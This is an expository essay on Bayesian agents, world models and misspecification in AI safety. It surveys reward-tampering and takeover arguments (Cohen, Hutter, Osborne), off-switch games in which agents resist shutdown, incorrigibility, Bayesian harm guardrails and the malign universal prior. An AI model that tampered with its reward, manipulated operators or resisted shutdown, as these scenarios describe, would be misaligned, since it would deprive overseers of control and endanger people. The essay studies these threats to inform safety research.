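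A language model's sources include everyone who wrote its training text, and the prompt takes the place of the history. According to Genewein and colleagues, the same method could in principle produce a universal predictor like Solomonoff's, so they regard training on internet text as an approximation to universal prediction that improves with scale.

On this view, realizability means that the process generating a network's inputs in use also generated some of its training data. Otherwise, the network is misspecified. Suppose the network trained on the two coins is given flips that alternate, starting with heads. An ideal network gives heads a probability of 0.5 before each head and 0.82 before each tail. Its log loss averages 1.2 nats per flip, compared with 0.69 for always giving heads a probability of 0.5, and its predictions never improve.

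### Where the resemblance ends

A real network might not behave like this. Under the mixture, the probability of a hundred alternating flips is below $10^{-52}$, so the training data would almost certainly contain no such sequence. The mixture still gives a definite forecast after those flips, but the network was never trained to match it there. The network might predict the alternation correctly or do even worse than the mixture, depending on its architecture and the details of its training.

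This also weakens the guarantees. On every sequence, a Bayes mixture's total log loss exceeds that of its best model by at most a fixed amount. A network with nearly minimal training loss is close to the mixture only on average over its training data, so its predictions can be far from the mixture's on sequences that are rare in that data.

Another difference is that the network learns to predict its own actions as well as their consequences, like the self-predicting agents of Meulemans and colleagues, because its training text records both. When it acts, its output becomes evidence about what kind of source it is continuing. If a language model writes a careless line of code, an ideal mixture would give more weight to the hypothesis that the programmer is careless, and so assign a higher probability to further careless code.

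Meulemans and colleagues note that developers also typically use the trained predictor as the starting point for a policy, which they then improve with model-free reinforcement learning. After this second stage, the probabilities that the network gives to its own next words determine what the agent does. They are no longer forecasts of what a human author would write, so the argument about log loss doesn't apply to them.

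### A model that can be recovered from an agent's choices

Even an agent trained without a model may have to learn how its environment works to succeed. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this claim for agents that can pursue many goals. They define a goal as a sequence of stages, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of stages.

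Their method infers the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a lever gives a reward with probability 0.3, and an experimenter offers the agent two goals. It can press a red button and aim for at most $k$ rewards from the next hundred pulls, or press a blue button and aim for more than $k$. An agent that always picks the goal it is more likely to achieve presses blue when $k$ is 29 or less and red when $k$ is 30 or more. The experimenter can infer from this switch that the lever gives a reward about 30% of the time, without looking inside the agent or watching any pulls.

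The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that for every goal of depth up to $n$, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. If $P$ is the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state, the experimenter can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, $n = 101$ and $P = 0.3$, the error is at most 0.07. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate gives the same bound if it does so for goals up to a depth of 901. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the bound with $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$ is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent might treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues point out that agents with limited competence need not learn rare transitions, which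 could include emergencies. They also prove that nothing can be inferred about the transition probabilities from an agent that is competent only at goals it must reach on the next step.

The theorem assumes a finite environment whose rules don't change, in which the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. The last condition excludes traps. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents on random experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

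*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, if $\delta$ is below ½. Otherwise an agent could press red and blue equally often and reveal nothing. The paper also extends the theorem to agents that don't see the full state. This extension may be less relevant to language-model agents than it seems, because the goals in the proof refer to the hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. Moving at random is good enough for these goals because there is no penalty for taking a long time, and Cifuentes notes that adding one might make the result false. If the goals referred only to observations, an agent could be optimal without knowing the hidden environment.

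The theorem doesn't show that any agent plans. Richens and colleagues stress that the model is encoded in the policy, and that the agent may not use it for planning. The theorem also doesn't show that current systems meet its conditions. An agent may write good software and still be unable to judge whether a lever is more likely than not to pay more than 29 times.

### Good predictions without a coherent map

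Predicting well on familiar data requires less than achieving many goals does, and a network can do it with a very poor model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi routes in Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point and a destination, followed by directions such as "east" or "north". One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and one from random walks.

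All three networks did extremely well on the usual tests. Their top prediction was a legal turn almost every time, and the first network found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of locations. Vafa and colleagues could also identify the current intersection from the networks' internal activity in more than 90% of cases.

They then tested whether a network predicts the same possible continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. A network with a correct map would score 1. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, the one trained on altered distances 0.05, and the one trained on random walks 0.50. The test is strict, since a pair of routes fails if the network treats even one continuation differently. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from the routes of the network trained on random walks, it contained streets that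 had impossible orientations or passed over others. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate gave a much better map.

The errors caused more invalid routes when Vafa and colleagues introduced detours, sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. Without detours, the network trained on altered distances produced a valid route 96% of the time. This fell to 64% with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, and to 4% with a 10% chance. The network trained on random walks was much more robust, and 97% of its routes were valid even when a random legal turn replaced half of its choices.

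This fits the view of training data as a prior. Shortest routes contain almost no evidence about what to do after a wrong turn. A Bayes mixture over such routes would give most detours a probability near zero, so failing after a detour isn't evidence that the model differs from a mixture. The score of 0.50 after training on random walks is harder to explain this way, because those walks covered every kind of legal turn.

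Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, its answers about which further clues were possible usually differed between the two sets, and it scored 0.21. Much more capable language models have since replaced those tested, so the scores may not apply to current systems.

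A later experiment examined what a network carries over to a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. The predicted forces were wrong, and the formulas that best described them were nonsensical and differed between five samples of solar systems. A comparison system given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

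They found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks trained to reconstruct the board from the moves often got the board wrong but still got the set of legal next moves right. The networks had recovered enough of the board to predict moves. This resembles value equivalence, where a model keeps only what is needed for its purpose.

The theory concerns only the probabilities that a model gives, so the orbit experiment doesn't show that the network was a bad model in that sense. A network that always predicted positions correctly would be a true model even if it hadn't learned Newton's law, and an agent could plan with it as long as the agent's goals concerned positions. But the experiment does show that accurate forecasts of one quantity may be little help with another, which matters if a designer later gives the agent a goal that involves forces.

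These results are consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which assumes that an agent is broadly competent. A driver with that competence could reach any destination by way of any specified intersection, and so could handle a detour. The networks trained on shortest routes couldn't handle detours, so they didn't meet the theorem's assumption.

### Must a general agent predict its environment?

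AIXI separates prediction from planning. Genewein and colleagues suggest that current AI could do the same, with a large trained network as the predictor and search and planning added on top. They consider it an open question how far the programs that now surround language models do this, and how far reinforcement learning teaches the networks to plan internally. They list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as weaknesses of today's systems, and say their arguments for this approach are neither complete nor conclusive.

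If a planner searched through the forecasts of a network that matched a Bayes mixture, it would explore as the Bayes-optimal agent does, without a separate rule for exploration. This is not guaranteed if the network is only a starting point for model-free training.

Kim and Lee show that an agent doesn't strictly need to predict its environment, since their idealised agent predicts only its own future reward. It learns from the total reward over the $H$ steps after its earlier actions. It adds these totals to its history only at intervals, because it has to wait $H$ steps to find out each one.

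The agent still needs a form of realizability, and its future rewards depend on its policy, which depends on its predictors. Kim and Lee handle this self-reference with reflective oracles. They also show that their agent need not be self-optimising in classes of environments where AIXI is.

Kim and Lee's result does not contradict the conclusion of Richens and colleagues that no model-free path leads to general agents, because the two papers use "model" differently. Kim and Lee's agent has no component that predicts the environment, and it pursues a single reward. An agent with one goal may never need to know most of its environment's probabilities. If a similar agent received many different goals as part of its observations and learned to achieve them well enough, an experimenter could recover those probabilities from its choices, even though the agent never calculated them.

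### Which results apply to which systems

The results about planning with a wrong model apply most directly to MuZero, Dreamer and Pinductor. Their models are explicit, so engineers can compare a plan's predicted reward with the reward it actually earns, and the planner can choose a plan because the model's prediction for it is too high. For MuZero, the errors that matter are in its predicted values.

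The theory of Bayes mixtures is a reasonable idealisation of language models before reinforcement learning, with the training distribution in place of the prior. The log loss argument supports this, and the taxi experiments are consistent with it, since broader training data led to a more reliable network. The incoherent maps are evidence that actual networks can fall well short of the ideal even on the kinds of data they were trained on.

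The evidence that present systems learn models and plan with them is weakest for language-model agents trained with reinforcement learning. The theorem of Richens and colleagues gives a reason to expect these agents to encode more accurate information about their environments as they become competent at longer and more varied tasks. It doesn't establish that they hold beliefs, update them by Bayes' rule or plan with them. The *Epistemic Traps* experiments don't settle this either, since an agent with a short memory and no false beliefs could have made similar choices. A better test would add detours to an agent's tasks and check whether its predictions about the results of each action explain how it recovers.

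## Which arguments about advanced AI depend on the assumption?

Researchers also use the Bayesian planner to reason about AI systems far more capable than today's. Some argue that such a system would be dangerous, and others propose ways to make it safe. Most of these arguments assume that at least one of the agent's models is right about something specific, such as where the agent's reward comes from, what people want or which actions cause harm.

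### An agent that tests where its reward comes from

In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably take control of whatever delivers its reward. Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Decoder that deploying such an agent would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival.

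Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. Two models explain all the rewards so far equally well. In the distal model, the reward is the number on the box, while in the proximal model, it is the number the camera films. An agent certain of the distal model would try to improve the world. But if the proximal model is true, the agent would get more reward by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

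Cohen and his co-authors need six assumptions to get from there to their conclusion:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't consider the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one from the start.
4. Testing the two models costs it little.
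5. Some course of action open to it would secure its control over the reward.
6. It can probably beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent holds up the paper or runs a similar test. The reward depends on what the camera sees, so the agent rejects the distal model. It then tries to keep a 1 in front of the camera forever, and people who would switch the agent off threaten that goal. More resources always help a little. In Cohen's example, an agent raises its probability of permanent maximum reward from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$, perhaps by building a defence against comets. People want some of the same energy to grow food, and the last two assumptions imply that they lose the competition for it.

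Whether the agent runs the test depends on the same arithmetic as in the lever problem. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step. A test forfeits one step's reward if the distal model is true, and otherwise brings a reward of 1 per step from then on. With $n$ steps left, the test is worthwhile if the weight on the proximal model is above $0.6/(0.4n+0.6)$. For a million steps, the threshold is about 1.5 in a million. If the proximal model takes 20 more bits to describe than the distal model, its weight is about one in a million, so the agent doesn't run the test with a million steps left but does with two million.

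An agent can therefore be safe because its horizon is short or because its prior strongly favours the distal model. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards violates the fourth assumption, because a test would take up too much of the time it cares about. But Cohen warns that even an agent with a one-hour horizon might try to break the clock that ends the hour. Cohen thinks a chess program is safe because of its prior, since "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler model than one with a planet, a computer and people who could interfere with it.

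Cohen also describes a way to violate the fifth assumption. The agent and a human operator share a sealed room, and the agent cares only about rewards it receives before the door opens. It might manipulate the operator into rewarding false answers, but it would gain nothing from events outside. Another of his proposals, the pessimistic agent with a mentor, plans for the worst case, so it has reason to avoid an unprecedented experiment even if the information would be valuable. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* quotes him asking whether technical researchers could design advanced agents that avoid the paper's assumptions.

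### If the proximal model is missing

The argument doesn't require a completely true model. The agent must give enough weight to some model in which interfering with the signal increases reward, and that model must be accurate enough for the agent's plans to work. A rough proximal model could be enough. After the test with the paper, it would predict the rewards better than the distal model, so Bayes' rule would shift weight towards it even if it were wrong about many other things.

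If the class contains no such model, the argument no longer implies that the agent will take control of its reward, but the agent still may not do what its designers want. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen discusses a game in which the goal is to reach a star that has always been on the right-hand side of the screen. An agent that is certain its goal is to go right will walk away from the star when the star moves. Cohen describes an agent that misgeneralises its goal in this way as not open-minded enough to entertain the truth, and he expects this failing to limit how capable an agent can become. An agent that considered both goals would try one and change its behaviour as soon as the reward failed to appear, but only if it still received rewards after training.

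Designers might also try to remove the proximal model. An interviewer suggested putting paper in front of the camera during training and marking those rewards as false. Cohen replied that the mark has to reach the agent through some physical signal, such as a button. The proximal model then needs only an extra clause saying that the reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Repeated changes like this might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent never considers it, and Cohen would like researchers to study whether that could work.

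An agent with only distal models would be safe because it was misspecified, which is hard to rely on. If someone left a sheet of paper in front of the camera, the agent's reward would depend on the paper. The agent would have to treat this as noise or as a strange effect on the box. If its models allowed for neither, it would have no beliefs left to plan with.

### Must a trained agent pursue reward?

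The Bayesian planner is defined to maximise reward, but a trained neural network may not pursue it. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. Such an agent would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. Turner argues that training need not produce such agents, because the training algorithm uses reward to adjust the network's parameters, and nothing requires the network to represent reward or aim for it.

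One of Cohen's interviewers compared this to breeding dogs. A breeder picks the dog in each litter that does a task best and breeds from it. The descendants become good at the task, although no dog learns why the breeder chose its ancestors.

Turner added a note in 2023 that his essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly according to the rewards it receives. The essay therefore doesn't contradict a result about AIXI. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* adds that it matters whether the agent is still learning as it acts, because reward stops changing its dispositions once training ends.

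Cohen gives two replies. First, an agent playing a series of unfamiliar video games has to work out what counts as success in each one, so it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. It could then interfere with that observation. For a chatbot, the observation might be a user typing "perfect, that's great". Second, Cohen doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to. A system trained for one narrow task could be an exception. In Cohen's terms, saying that a chess program "just wants to win at chess" means that it has an overwhelming prior for the distal model.

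The interviewers also raised the example of evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success without making most of them pursue it directly. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and can test a disposition only in real lives. Sperm banks, for example, have not existed long enough to affect human dispositions. A training algorithm with a model of the world could use it to test policies in situations that have never occurred, and remove those that pursue something merely correlated with reward.

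Turner's objection seems right about what follows from the training method alone. Cohen's first reply gives a reason to expect something like reward-seeking, but only in systems that must learn what to aim for while they work. We would still need evidence about a particular network to show that it considers the proximal model at all.

### Why an uncertain agent might accept being switched off

An agent that could be wrong about what people want can learn from a person who tries to stop it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out the idea behind this approach in three principles: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain at first what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

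*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the simplest case. A robot is considering an action that has some value $U$ for a human. It can act without asking the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. The human knows $U$ and the robot doesn't. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action if $U$ is positive and switches the robot off if $U$ is negative.

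Suppose the robot believes that $U$ is −1 or 2 with even odds. Acting has an expected value of 0.5. Waiting has an expected value of 1.0, because the human would stop the action if it were worth −1. In general, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

$$\Delta = \min\Big\{\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0) \,\Big\}$$

This can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both good and bad values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to the theorem that free information never lowers expected value. The robot defers for the same reason the lever agent tries lever B.

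Now suppose the robot considers only the values 1 and 2, with even odds.

| Values the robot considers | Acting | Waiting, if the human never errs | Waiting, if the human errs 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.985 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.485 |

In the second row, the robot is certain that the action is good, so it can't learn anything useful from the human's decision. It therefore expects waiting to be no better than acting, and worse if there is even a slight chance of human error. If the action's true value is −5, the robot acts expecting 1.5 and causes a loss of 5 that waiting would almost certainly have prevented.

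An attempt to stop the robot wouldn't correct this belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a human who makes mistakes more often when little is at stake and allows an action worth $U$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a higher $\beta$ means more mistakes. With $\beta = 1$, she would stop an action worth 1 about 27% of the time and one worth 2 about 12% of the time. If the robot sees her reach for the switch, its estimate of $U$ falls from 1.5 to 1.31. No number of attempts can bring the estimate below 1, because the robot has no model that lets it interpret them as anything but mistakes.

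Even a robot that gives the true value some probability may not defer to the human. Suppose the true value is −5, and the robot gives it a probability of one in a thousand and divides the rest equally between 1 and 2. If it thinks the human errs equally often in either direction, it defers only when it puts her error rate below about one in 300.

### Confidence, obedience and private information

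The advantage of waiting also shrinks as the robot learns. If its belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean 1 and a standard deviation of 1, waiting for a rational human is worth 0.083 more than acting. At a standard deviation of 0.25, the advantage is about 0.000002, so even a very small chance of human error outweighs it. This does little harm if the robot's models are right, because the robot has learned that the action is almost certainly good. But a robot whose models are all wrong can become equally confident in a wrong estimate, as the agent with the faulty scale did.

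Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. They note that the human is the only source of information in their game, and that if there were another, a robot might disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide. They left the effects of misspecification to future work.

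Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) gives examples in which a robot loses its reason to follow shutdown commands because programmers made errors in its possible reward functions. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general theory behind the off-switch game.) Carey argued for systems whose obedience depends on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that people have verified.

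Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in 2017 that an agent that infers an imperfect human's preferences and acts on them can do better than one that follows literal instructions (summarised in *The Veto Variable*, 2026). Suppose someone always wants coffee but asks for tea by mistake one morning in ten. An obedient robot brings the right drink 90% of the time, while a robot that has learned the preference from hundreds of requests brings coffee every time. But if the person really does want tea one morning in ten, and the robot's models allow only for a fixed preference, it still brings coffee every time because it treats each request for tea as a mistake.

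*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows how to calculate the robot's choice for any belief about the value and any pattern of human error. Its main theorem reduces the choice to five statistics. This covers false beliefs too, but it doesn't guarantee that the choice will be good for the human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) notes that its example assumes both players know the prior, which is unlikely in real applications.

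Deferring to a human isn't always an agent's best choice, even when its beliefs are correct. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead an agent to resist shutdown even if it shares the human's goals. Suppose a robot knows that an action is worth 2. The human knows only that it is worth −3 or 2 with even odds, so she would stop the robot. Waiting for her decision then yields 0, while acting yields 2. The robot has no reason to defer, even though its model is true, because the human knows less than it does.

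Other researchers try to make an agent accept shutdown without relying on its uncertainty about human preferences. Elliott Thornley proposes giving an agent incomplete preferences, so that it is neutral between shorter and longer trajectories. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), by Aran Nayebi, uses several utility functions in strict order of priority. Under one of its definitions, an off switch works if the agent would turn off after waiting and receiving an "off" command. An agent built this way doesn't need a true model of human preferences to defer, but it still needs to predict what the switch will do. If its model of the wiring is wrong, it could cut the connection while believing the switch still works.

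### Putting a limit on the probability of harm

Bayesian models can also be used to check an agent's actions from outside. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocks it if the estimate is too high. The estimate should be at least as high as the true probability of harm, even though nobody knows which model of the world is true.

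The models have been compared to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory. Suppose three models have posterior weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their estimates of the probability that an action causes harm are 0.001, 0.01 and 0.5. The weighted average is about 0.054, so a guardrail that rejects actions above 0.1 would allow the action. If the third model is true, that average is about a ninth of the true probability. The guardrail could instead use the highest estimate from any plausible model.

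The hard part is deciding which models are plausible. Bengio and colleagues rank the models by posterior weight and keep each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all models ranked above it. With $\alpha = 0.05$, all three models in the example qualify, and the guardrail uses 0.5. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.2 excludes the third model, and the guardrail then uses 0.01.

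If the true model $\mu$ has a prior weight $w(\mu)$ and $\alpha$ is below $\delta\, w(\mu)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the guardrail never underestimates the risk. This is because, when $\mu$ generates the data, one divided by its posterior weight doesn't rise on average, so the probability that this number ever grows to $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, then, the true model's weight never falls below $\delta\, w(\mu)$, which is above $\alpha$, so the model stays on the list. The result holds even if the observations depend on each other and on the agent's earlier actions.

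When the prior weight $w(\mu)$ is small, the guarantee requires a very small $\alpha$. If $w(\mu)$ is $2^{-20}$ and $\delta$ is 1%, $\alpha$ must be below about one in a hundred million. An $\alpha$ this small makes the guardrail include models that fit the data very badly, and one of them may predict harm from almost anything.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a machine with ten levers that explodes if a reward is too high. Each lever has ten features, and a hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determines which of them add to the reward. The agent starts with equal weight on all 1,024 possible vectors and has up to 25 pulls. With a very low $\alpha$, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the machine rarely exploded but the agent earned little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, explosions were frequent, and the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of the dangerous actions.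 Even a guardrail given the true probabilities often failed to prevent an explosion when it allowed a risk of 0.1 per pull. If every pull carries that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is about 93%.

The true vector was always among the 1,024, so the experiment tests what the agent loses by being cautious, but not misspecification. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true model is missing and observations are independent, the posterior still concentrates on the models closest to the true one. The bound on harm may still fail, because the closest models may all be wrong about the rare events that cause harm.

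Suppose a tank's pressure varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1, and the tank bursts if the pressure rises 5 above average. The true variation follows a Laplace distribution, but all the guardrail's models use bell curves. The closest bell curve has the right average and spread, but it gives a risk of one in 3.5 million per day, while the true risk is about one in 2,400. If the guardrail learns only from the pressure readings, then after enough readings every plausible model is close to that bell curve, so taking the highest estimate makes almost no difference.

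### Harm and the record of harm

The guardrail also has to learn what counts as harm, and it can hold two models of harm that parallel the two models of reward. In one, the harm variable is 1 when harm has occurred, and in the other it is 1 when the recording system reports harm. As long as the recording works, both models give every observation the same probability, so no amount of correct data favours the first. If someone tampers with the record, the data support the second.

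In Cohen's argument the proximal model creates the danger, but the guardrail is safer if its class contains both that model and the model of true harm. Bengio and colleagues show that the probability that both remain on the list until the recording first fails approaches 1 as $\alpha$ approaches zero. If the model of true harm counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper, without evidence of an earlier one. But someone must already have put a model that defines harm correctly into the class.

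They list further problems, including how to estimate the posterior and find the most cautious plausible model quickly enough. If a neural network makes the estimates, the agent that proposes actions may learn to exploit the network's errors. They also suggest working with partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong. This might remove the need for a single model that is right about everything.

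### Scientist AI and guaranteed safe AI

The guardrail is part of a research programme led by Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations instead of pursuing goals in the world. One part would generate theories, and another would use them to answer questions and estimate how certain the answers are. People could use it for research or to check the actions of other AI systems. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

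A system that chooses no actions can't make the mistake of neglecting lever B because it expects too little from it. But it can still be confidently wrong, like the agent with the faulty scale, because its stated uncertainty covers only the theories it can express. If a new chemical is toxic but a Scientist AI has no theory in which it is, the AI may give a confident, false answer when asked whether the chemical is safe. Its answers would be more reliable if it could recognise when none of its theories fits, but Bayes' rule alone doesn't enable it to do that.

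In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", an approach that requires proof of safety before deployment. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, the approach has three components: a world model that describes the consequences of actions, a safety specification that defines unacceptable states, and a verifier that checks that a policy avoids them. The world model can be a distribution over hypotheses. The guarantees are quantitative, but some may be probabilistic or hold only in the limit, and whether the programme can work is still an open question.

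A proof of this kind is about the world model, so it applies to the world only as far as the model does. Suppose the verifier proves that a policy has at most a 0.1% chance of disaster over a thousand steps. If the model misplaces 0.01% of the probability at each step, the chance that the real history differs from the modelled one at some point can be up to 9.5%, and the true chance of disaster could be as high as about 9.6%. The proof is still useful because it rules out errors in the policy, leaving the model to be checked. A weaker guarantee requires only an upper limit on the model's error, not exact realizability. But someone has to justify that limit for situations the system hasn't yet encountered, including those its own actions bring about.

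### Models that contain other agents

A larger model class is more likely to include the true environment. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that the largest class anyone has proposed, the set of all programs covered by the Solomonoff prior, introduces a new danger. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops his argument. Some short programs simulate whole universes. Intelligent beings might evolve in one of these universes and work out that agents elsewhere make decisions with the Solomonoff prior. They could then try to influence those decisions.

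They would do this by controlling what the program prints. A program that simulates a universe also has to specify where in that universe to read its output. The inhabitants could look for an easily specified place and write there exactly what some distant agent observes. Once the agent gave their universe enough weight, they could change the output at an important moment to make the agent act as they wished.

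The true model can start with less weight than the rival program because it has a long description too. In an invented example, the true model needs 400 bits for the laws of physics and 300 bits to find the agent's camera and translate the physics into images. The rival needs 450 bits for its own physics, 50 bits for the place to read and 30 bits for the inhabitants' choice of which agent to imitate. The totals are 700 bits for the true model and 530 for the rival, so the rival starts with $2^{170}$ times as much weight. The rival saves bits because its inhabitants only need to imitate agents whose decisions matter to them, whereas the true model has to locate one camera among everything in the universe.

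Realizability holds in this example, and so does the bound on total prediction error. The rival program loses ten bits of its lead each time it gives the actual percept a probability of about one in a thousand and the true model gives it nearly 1. It could make 17 such errors before its lead was gone. The bound limits how much the inhabitants can mislead the agent in total, but they can choose when to do it, and one false forecast could be enough if it concerned an irreversible action.

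Nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior, so critics ask whether the argument applies to an agent that someone could build. The prior ignores how long a program takes to run, so it includes models that simulate a universe in which a civilisation evolves. An agent with a limited computer couldn't run such a model, but it might use a faster calculation that gives the same forecasts, if one exists.

*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* contains an objection to the argument it names. The argument requires beings inside one of the agent's models to understand the agent's prior well enough to control it, using less computing power than the agent needs to use the prior. The objector says that such a gap may be possible but would be surprising enough to be very interesting. The reply is that gaps like this are common, because algorithms that solve the same problem often differ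 greatly in efficiency. That shows the gap isn't absurd, but it doesn't establish that the beings could predict this particular agent with little enough computation.

If the agent uses an approximation of the Solomonoff prior, the inhabitants of its models may have to reason with a rougher approximation, whose models contain even rougher ones. Critics also ask whether the forecasts converge across these levels, and the general argument doesn't establish that they do.

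Demski and Garrabrant describe a related danger that doesn't require other universes. An agent that searches for good solutions may create smaller optimisers as part of its own reasoning, perhaps unintentionally. These can cause problems if they become powerful and have different goals from the agent's, so the agent has to keep them weak, contain them or make sure their goals match its own.

How much such models matter also depends on how the agent uses its model class. If it plans with the average of its models, a false model with enough weight can lead it to take a harmful action. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail instead uses the highest estimate of harm, so while the true model stays on the list, no other model can make a harmful action look safe, and a manipulative model could only make harmless actions look dangerous. But if the true model starts at a weight of $2^{-700}$, the guardrail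 would need an $\alpha$ so small that it would probably block almost everything.
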